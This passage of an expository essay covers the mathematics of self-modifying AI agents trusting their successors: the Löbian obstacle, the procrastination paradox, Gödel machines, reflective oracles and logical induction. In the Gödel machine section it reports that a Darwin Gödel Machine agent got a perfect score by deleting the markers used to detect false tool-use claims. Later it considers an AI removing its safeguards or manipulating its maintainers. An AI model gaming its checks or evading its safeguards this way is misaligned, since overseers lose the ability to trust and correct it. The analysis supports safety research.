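A chain of agents could go on forever if each agent trusted its successor, in the sense that its theory *T*ₙ proved the reflection principle for the successor's theory *T*ₙ₊₁. Such sequences of theories exist, but Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein proved that all the theories in them have only nonstandard models, so each theory is false of the ordinary whole numbers even if it is consistent.

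A story about a button shows what goes wrong. The agents want someone to press it, but they don't care when. Agent *n* uses *T*ₙ and presses the button unless *T*ₙ proves that a later agent will. *T*ₙ can prove the following:

1. Agent *n* + 1 will press the button unless *T*ₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will (from its code).
2. If *T*ₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will press the button, then a later agent will (*T*ₙ trusts *T*ₙ₊₁).
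3. So agent *n* + 1 or a later agent will press the button (lines 1 and 2).

Agent *n* therefore does not press the button. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it, and line 3 is false for every *n*. None of the agents finds a contradiction, because no amount of waiting refutes the claim that someone will eventually press the button. In a nonstandard model of the theory, the claim is true because someone presses the button at an extra "time" later than all the ordinary ones.

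If all the agents use ZFC instead, line 2 isn't available and the first agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox, and that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The obstacle therefore seems less like a technicality, since an agent that trusted its successors too readily could put off an important task forever.

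Payor's change also allows procrastination if we use it for this kind of goal. Suppose an agent counts as good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably good. An agent that does nothing except hand over to itself is then good if and only if it is provably good. By Löb's answer to Henkin's question, such a statement is always provable, so the agent counts as good even though it never presses the button. The chocolate problem avoids this because every program in the chain must itself say yes to chocolate.

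A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubts that there is a problem to solve. The agents' reasoning has an inductive step but no starting point, and this can happen only if the chain of successors never has to end. In a finite universe, or if the first agent builds in a countdown, some agent knows that it is the last and presses the button. The commenter is right, and a deadline would be a sensible precaution for any real task. But a deadline again limits the number of successors, which is what made the descending ladder unattractive.

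Fallenstein and Soares prefer to limit what the agents trust each other about. Fallenstein had found an infinite sequence of theories, all true of the ordinary numbers, in which each theory trusts the next only for statements of the form "this checkable property holds at every time". "The AI never destroys the world" has this form, because it means that the AI has not destroyed the world by time 1, by time 2, and so on. "Someone will press the button" does not have this form, so the agents cannot use line 2 of the paradox.

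Agents can use this sequence to make an unlimited number of rewrites, and even to compare expected utilities if utility counts for less the later it arrives. The total after some distant date is then too small to matter much, so the comparison reduces to infinitely many finite calculations, each of which must give the right result. Of the workarounds that change the theory, this one seems to give up the least that matters for safety, although its agents still can't trust a successor's proof that something good will happen eventually.

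### Gödel machines, with and without proofs

Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine runs an initial program while searching for proofs from axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and goals. It rewrites itself only after it finds a proof that switching to the new program now has higher expected utility than continuing the search.

Fallenstein and Soares treat the Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine. The Löbian obstacle then prevents it from proving that a new machine using the same theory is reliable, or that its present self is. The second failure blocks even simple improvements. If the machine's theory is inconsistent, a future version could prove anything, and might happen to adopt the best possible policy through an invalid argument. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any change is strictly better than carrying on as it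 is.

Two recent systems replace the proof with tests. Jenny Zhang and colleagues observe that most useful changes to a program cannot in practice be proved beneficial. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the code that directs it. The system picks an agent, has it edit its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. Versions that still work go into the archive, even if they score worse than their parents, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

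The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues published later that year, changes how the system picks an agent to modify. They found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do, so they estimate its promise from the scores of the descendants it already has. The system beat earlier self-improving coding agents on both benchmarks with less computing time. Its best agent matched the top checked results of human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of similar problems.

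Neither system has to prove anything about itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them, but they also have no assurance about anything the tests leave out. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to stop its language model from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the log markers the experimenters used to detect such claims. A proof about the same score would have had the same flaw, because the score was the wrong measure, but it would have covered every input.

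Ruling out rare failures by testing also takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a version fails less than once in a million uses, someone has to run about three million independent trials without a failure, then repeat them for the next version. This hardly matters for coding agents that people supervise and can switch off, and benchmark tests have produced improvements that proofs have not, but the number of trials matters much more if a single failure could be disastrous.

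### Whether the obstacle is an illusion

Some people deny that the Löbian obstacle exists. They point out that any agent that acts on its proofs already believes, in effect, that its logic *L* is sound. This belief connects the formulas of *L* to the world, so it is not a formula of *L*, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent with this belief can trust every valid proof in *L*, whoever produced it. People rely on each other's proofs every day without first proving that logic is sound.

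Demski replies that this describes the situation without changing it. If we write the belief in *L* down as an axiom, we get a stronger logic, *L*′. An agent that uses *L*′ can trust agents that use only *L*, but not agents that share its belief in *L*. If the axiom also covers the logic that results from adding it, that logic is almost always inconsistent. If we don't write the belief down and the agent reasons exactly as before, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument still applies to it. Demski therefore asks for a description of an agent that would do something different.

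The agent doesn't need to care what its successor believes if it can check each of the successor's proofs in *L* before anyone acts on it. If the proof is valid, the agent can accept the conclusion, just as a kernel does. This defence doesn't work if the agent has to approve the successor first and the successor will then act alone.

We could build the belief into the agent's rule for acting, so that the agent also acts when *L* proves that a safety proof exists. This agent could approve the successor in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model. But a successor with the new rule might also act on a proof that a proof exists. The agent would then need one more level of trust, as with the successor that Payor's program rejects. Demski seems right that the obstacle is real, at least for agents that have to prove their successors safe in advance.

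He has nevertheless lost interest in logical solutions because he thinks agents that reason with probabilities can get strong enough results by less suspicious means. He would also rather prove safety properties of a whole system than require a proof for every action.

### A core that successors may not alter

Designers can also avoid the obstacle by fixing the core in advance. The AI may rewrite everything else, including the programs that search for proofs, but every version has to submit its proposed actions to the same core. The designers argue from outside that if the core is sound, no version will take an unsafe action. The AI doesn't need to prove the reflection principle, because it never has to decide whether to trust the core.

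This is a more flexible form of the chocolate program that accepts only exact copies of itself, since only the core has to be identical. Milawa already works this way inside a single prover, because the rule that lets it replace its proof checker never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed part, though one without proofs. Its agents can't alter the language model they run on or the procedure that selects and tests them.

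The AI can't improve a fixed core, so any mistake in it stays until people find and correct it. Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026 alone. The core's axioms are fixed too, so it will never accept a safety proof that requires stronger ones. These drawbacks seem acceptable if people remain in charge of updates, which they could check with all the methods they use for kernels today.

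Ensuring that every successor uses the core is harder. Fallenstein and Soares treat building a new system elsewhere as no different in principle from moving a robot's arm. They also expect that a self-improving AI may switch to a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers. The core can recognise an exact copy of itself in a new system by comparing the code. If the new system does its checking differently, the core must either reject it or prove that its checking is reliable. When the new system's logic is as strong as the core's, that proof runs into the Löbian obstacle again.

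The core also can't assess an action that the AI never submits to it. Demski and colleagues therefore want assurance that an AI will have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by changing its own code or by manipulating people. An AI that wanted a different core could try to persuade its maintainers to install one, and they would have to judge the replacement without the AI's help.

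## Using probabilities instead of proofs for self-trust

An agent that chooses by expected value only has to estimate how likely its successor's conclusions are to be true, not prove them. Its estimates must then cover sentences about the estimates themselves, and one of these is a new version of the Liar sentence.

P(φ) is the probability the agent gives to a sentence φ. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence *G* that is equivalent to "P(*G*) is below 0.8". If the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly, every value of P(*G*) leads to a contradiction. If P(*G*) is below 0.8, the agent is certain that it is, and therefore certain of *G*, so P(*G*) is 1. If P(*G*) is 0.8 or more, the agent is certain of that too, and therefore certain that *G* is false, so P(*G*) is 0.

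A tiny imprecision removes the problem. If P(*G*) is 0.8 and the agent knows this only to within some very small margin, it can't tell whether the value is slightly below 0.8. It can then consistently assign an 80 percent probability to the value being slightly below 0.8. A logic with only true and false doesn't allow this, because it has no value that is close to true without being true.

### A probabilistic truth predicate

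Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász turned this idea into a theorem in 2013. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. They start with a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA) and add a symbol *P* for the probability of a sentence. They then look for an actual assignment of probabilities, ℙ, that is coherent, so that theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the usual laws of probability hold. It must also satisfy this reflection schema for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

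$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\,a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\,\big) = 1$$

In words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The corner quotes mean that *P* applies to the code number of φ.

The schema forces ℙ(*G*) to be exactly 0.8. If ℙ(*G*) were 0.7, ℙ would assign probability 1 to the statement that ℙ(*G*) lies between 0.6 and 0.75. That statement implies *G*, so ℙ(*G*) would also have to be 1, which is a contradiction. A value of 0.9 fails in the same way. At 0.8, the schema never forces ℙ(*G*) to be 0 or 1, because every open interval around 0.8 contains numbers on both sides of it. ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that ℙ(*G*) is within a millionth of 0.8, but only 0.2 to the true statement that ℙ(*G*) is not below 0.8.

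The proof that such a ℙ exists uses a fixed-point theorem that goes back to Shizuo Kakutani. For each coherent assignment ℙ, take the set of all coherent assignments that are certain of every interval statement true of ℙ. An assignment that belongs to its own set satisfies the schema. The theorem guarantees that there is one, mainly because of three facts:

- The set is never empty. The original theory has no axioms about *P*, so we can interpret *P* as ℙ without contradicting anything.
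- The average of two assignments in the set is also in the set, because if both are certain of a statement, so is their average.
- The sets behave well in the limit. If ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … approach ℙ, and assignments taken from their sets approach ℚ, then ℚ is in the set for ℙ. This depends on the open intervals. When ℙ(φ) is strictly between *a* and *b*, the later ℙₙ(φ) are too. With closed intervals, ℙ(φ) could be exactly 0.8 while every ℙₙ(φ) was slightly less, and the argument would fail.

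The theorem gives no way to calculate ℙ, and no program could do so. Suppose a program could estimate ℙ(φ) to within 0.1 for every φ. As in Panigrahy and Sharan's construction, we could then write a program *D* that returns 1 if the estimated probability of "*D* returns 0" is above one half, and 0 otherwise. *D* always stops, so the theory proves what it returns and the estimate would have to be right, but *D*'s rule makes it wrong. This rules out every computable coherent assignment, whether or not it satisfies the schema.

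ℙ also can't assign probability 1 to both its own coherence and its own schema. If it did, the argument that ℙ(*G*) is not below 0.8 could be repeated within ℙ. ℙ would then assign probability 1 to *G* being false, and ℙ(*G*) would be 0 instead of 0.8. Full confidence in the schema therefore has to come from outside ℙ, much as it does in Tarski's hierarchy.

Even so, the Löbian obstacle does not return in its old form. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Replacing "provable" in the derivability conditions shows why. If it becomes "at least 90 percent likely", D2 fails, because *P* and *P* → *Q* can each be 90 percent likely when *Q* is only 80 percent likely. If it becomes "has probability 1", D3 fails, because the schema makes ℙ assign probability 1 only to the statements that the probability is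 above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on, and never to the statement that it is exactly 1.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same idea to programs that predict each other. Its example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code. If each simulates the other, neither finishes. If both could predict perfectly, no pair of definite choices would be stable, because the loser would always do better by switching. An oracle that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help, because players that can consult it are no longer ordinary programs.

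A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Each question has the form "Does program *M* return 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where *M* always returns 0 or 1.

- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

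Now suppose *M* queries the oracle on whether *M* returns 1 with a probability greater than 0.8, then does the opposite, returning 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, because *M* would always do the opposite. But the oracle can answer yes at random 20 percent of the time. *M* then returns 1 with probability exactly 0.8, the one case in which random answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single oracle can do this for all such programs at once.

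An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let *u*₀ and *u*₁ be the utilities of their outcomes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that simulates both outcomes and returns 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, then asks the oracle whether the program's overall probability of returning 1 is greater than ½. The oracle answers yes if action 1 has the higher expected utility and no if action 0 does. If the simulated world contains other agents that choose the same way, the agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time.

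A successor that uses the same oracle is just another program in the agent's world, so the agent can compare building it with not building it without needing the reflection principle. However, no one can run a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that approach the right answers, but it may never show how close they are. The paper also describes the assumption that all players share one oracle as hard to justify. That assumption seems more reasonable for an agent and a successor it designs than for two strangers.

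### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that can in principle run on a computer. The algorithm avoids the contradiction with program *D* because its probabilities are coherent only in the limit, and on any given day some of them may be wrong.

The setting is a market that opens once a day. For each sentence φ, the market trades a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Its price on day *n*, written ℙₙ(φ), is the probability of φ that day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day *n*, for example, it may have published everything PA can prove in at most *n* characters.

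Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the day's prices. They must work out each day's strategy in polynomial time, and the amounts they trade must vary continuously with the prices. A trader's shares on day *n* have a possible value for each way of making sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not.

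Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each and risks only the money spent before the theorem is proved, so it exploits the market. Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 together, even if neither φ nor ψ is provable.

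The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a logical inductor. The algorithm that produces one works as follows:

1. It gives traders budgets, so that none can lose more than a fixed amount.
2. It combines the traders into one large firm. If any polynomial-time trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
3. Each day, it looks for prices at which the firm can't gain much. If the firm would buy a share, the price should rise, and if it would sell, the price should fall. Because strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees prices that need no further adjustment. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit.
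4. It searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*.

The firm's gains are then at most a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to less than a dollar, so it never exploits the market.

### How trading moves a paradoxical price to 0.8

For each day *n*, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day *n* is below 80 cents". The paradox resistance theorem states that

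$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) = 0.8$$

and the same holds for any other fraction strictly between 0 and 1.

If the price of χₙ is 70 cents on day *n*, then χₙ is true, so anyone who buys a share gains 30 cents. If the price is 85 cents, χₙ is false, so anyone who sells a share keeps the 85 cents. A trader who bought a whole share whenever the price was below 80 cents and sold one otherwise would profit at any price. The continuity condition forbids this sudden switch from buying to selling.

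A permitted trader might buy one share at 79 cents or less and sell one at 81 cents or more. Between those prices, it trades a fraction of a share that shrinks to zero at 80 cents. Once χₙ is settled, this trader never loses money. It gains at least 21 cents whenever the price is 79 cents or less, and at least 81 cents whenever the price is 81 cents or more. It can limit its risk by waiting for earlier bets to be settled before it makes new ones. If prices were outside this band on infinitely many days, its gains would have no limit, which the criterion rules out. So from some day on, the price stays between 79 and 81 cents. The same argument works for any narrower band around 80 cents, so the price converges to 80 cents.

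The price can't be 80 cents every day, however, because every χₙ would then be false and a trader who kept selling shares would gain 80 cents on each. The price has to fall slightly below 80 cents on some days and not on others, in a pattern that no polynomial-time trader can profit from. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8. After day *n*, anyone with enough computing power can check that day's price, and the price of χₙ then moves towards 0 or 1.

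### Trust in the theory and in later beliefs

Logical inductors also come to trust the theory they use, in a limited sense. Let *f* be any computable function, however fast it grows. If the theory *T* is consistent, the price on day *n* of

> "*T* has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols"

approaches 1 as *n* increases. Each of these statements is provable in *T*, but the proof may be far too long for anyone to find by day *n*. The statements are easy to write down, though, so a trader could buy the underpriced ones and wait. Pudlák's and Friedman's bounds make a certificate grow with the proofs it covers, whereas a price can be right without any certificate.

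A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it was refuted would pass this test too, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If a polynomial-time program lists inconsistent theories, one a day, the probability that the inductor assigns on day *n* to "the *n*th theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if the shortest proofs of a contradiction are very long.

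In the limit, a logical inductor over *T* assigns a probability below 1 to any sentence that *T* doesn't prove. If *T* is consistent, this includes the single sentence "*T* is consistent", which covers proofs of every length. So the second incompleteness theorem still applies, but it does much less harm to an agent that can act on a high probability.

The self-trust theorem concerns the market's own later prices. Very roughly, it states that

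$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \;\big|\; \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \;\gtrsim\; p$$

The left side is today's probability of φ on the condition that its later probability will be above *p*. The wavy sign means that the left side is at least *p*, apart from an error that disappears over time. For example, if the condition is that φ's later probability will be above 95 percent, then today's conditional probability of φ is at least about 95 percent, even if φ looks unlikely now without that condition. This is a probabilistic counterpart of the reflection principle.

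The exact theorem replaces the condition "above *p*" with one that takes effect gradually near *p*, because a sharp condition would give the wrong result for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be "my later price will be below 50 cents". If we learned that this price will be 50 cents or more, φ would be false, so its probability should be close to 0, not 50 percent. With the gradual condition, today's market can trust its later prices in general and still differ from them on such sentences.

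### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

These theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. They don't establish that any particular price is reasonable on a given day. We could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the market would still meet the criterion, because changing prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it does. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast prices improve are poor.

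The algorithm is also too slow to use. To test a single list of prices, it checks the firm's possible gains under every combination of truth values for the sentences traded that day. For 100 sentences, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. The paper that introduced the algorithm calls it theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, and points out that it doesn't make decisions.

For a system that approves changes to itself, I would add a more basic concern: a price is not a certificate.

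Probabilities avoid the Löbian obstacle by giving up the guarantee that made proofs attractive for long chains of rewrites. If a sound kernel accepts a safety proof, there are no failures in the cases the statement covers. A probability of 0.999999 that a rewrite is safe, even if accurate, leaves a one-in-a-million risk, and such risks add up over many rewrites.

### Choosing successors by expected value

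Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

Ordinary expected-utility agents can fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, then, the agent would prefer to turn itself into one that pays.

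Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from 2009, removes this motive for self-modification. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, as long as its utility depends only on how it behaves and not on how it produces that behaviour. The proof is short because the agent can always choose the behaviour that the modification would have caused. But an agent that works out every later action in advance doesn't need to trust anyone, so the result has little bearing on trust in successors whose actions the agent can't predict.

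UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but allows coordination failures. Imagine an agent that must press a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red now, and it would gain by changing itself. The main theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that such failures don't occur. It also assumes that each self-modification fixes only one other choice, and that the agent knows which decision rule it follows. The proof then compares two options:

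1. Modifying itself is worth the same as behaving identically now and making the forced choice later.
2. That is worth no more than making the best possible choice later.
3. The agent expects its own decision rule to do at least as well as that best choice.
4. So modifying itself is worth no more than leaving its decision rule alone.

Line 3 rests on a very strong assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent doesn't have to know what it will choose, but its estimate of how good the choice will be must be at least as high as the best achievable value. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They present their theorems as mathematical sketches.

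They would like to replace this assumption with logical induction, but it fits badly with UDT. A UDT agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They suggest extra conditions that might help but do not prove that these are enough. In *Coherent Care*, Demski writes that he has found it difficult to narrow his ideas for the next theorem to an achievable step.

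An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption in line 3. It shows that if the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, then modifying itself can look better by at most ε. If the agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards, the average apparent advantage of self-modification approaches zero under further assumptions.

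The result depends heavily on some of those assumptions. One version requires that the agent's actions in the two situations be statistically independent. It also requires that the best action not be self-modifying, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Another version drops both requirements, but the agent must try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Such exploration is reasonable for choosing between two buttons, but unacceptable if one of the actions is disastrous and impossible if the agent makes the decision only once.

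An average that approaches zero also permits infinitely many mistakes. An agent that made a bad modification on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would satisfy the theorem, because the mistakes become a vanishing share of its decisions. The results cover only modifications that leave the agent using the same system of prices. The note leaves open what happens when a successor runs its own logical inductor, as a newly built AI presumably would.
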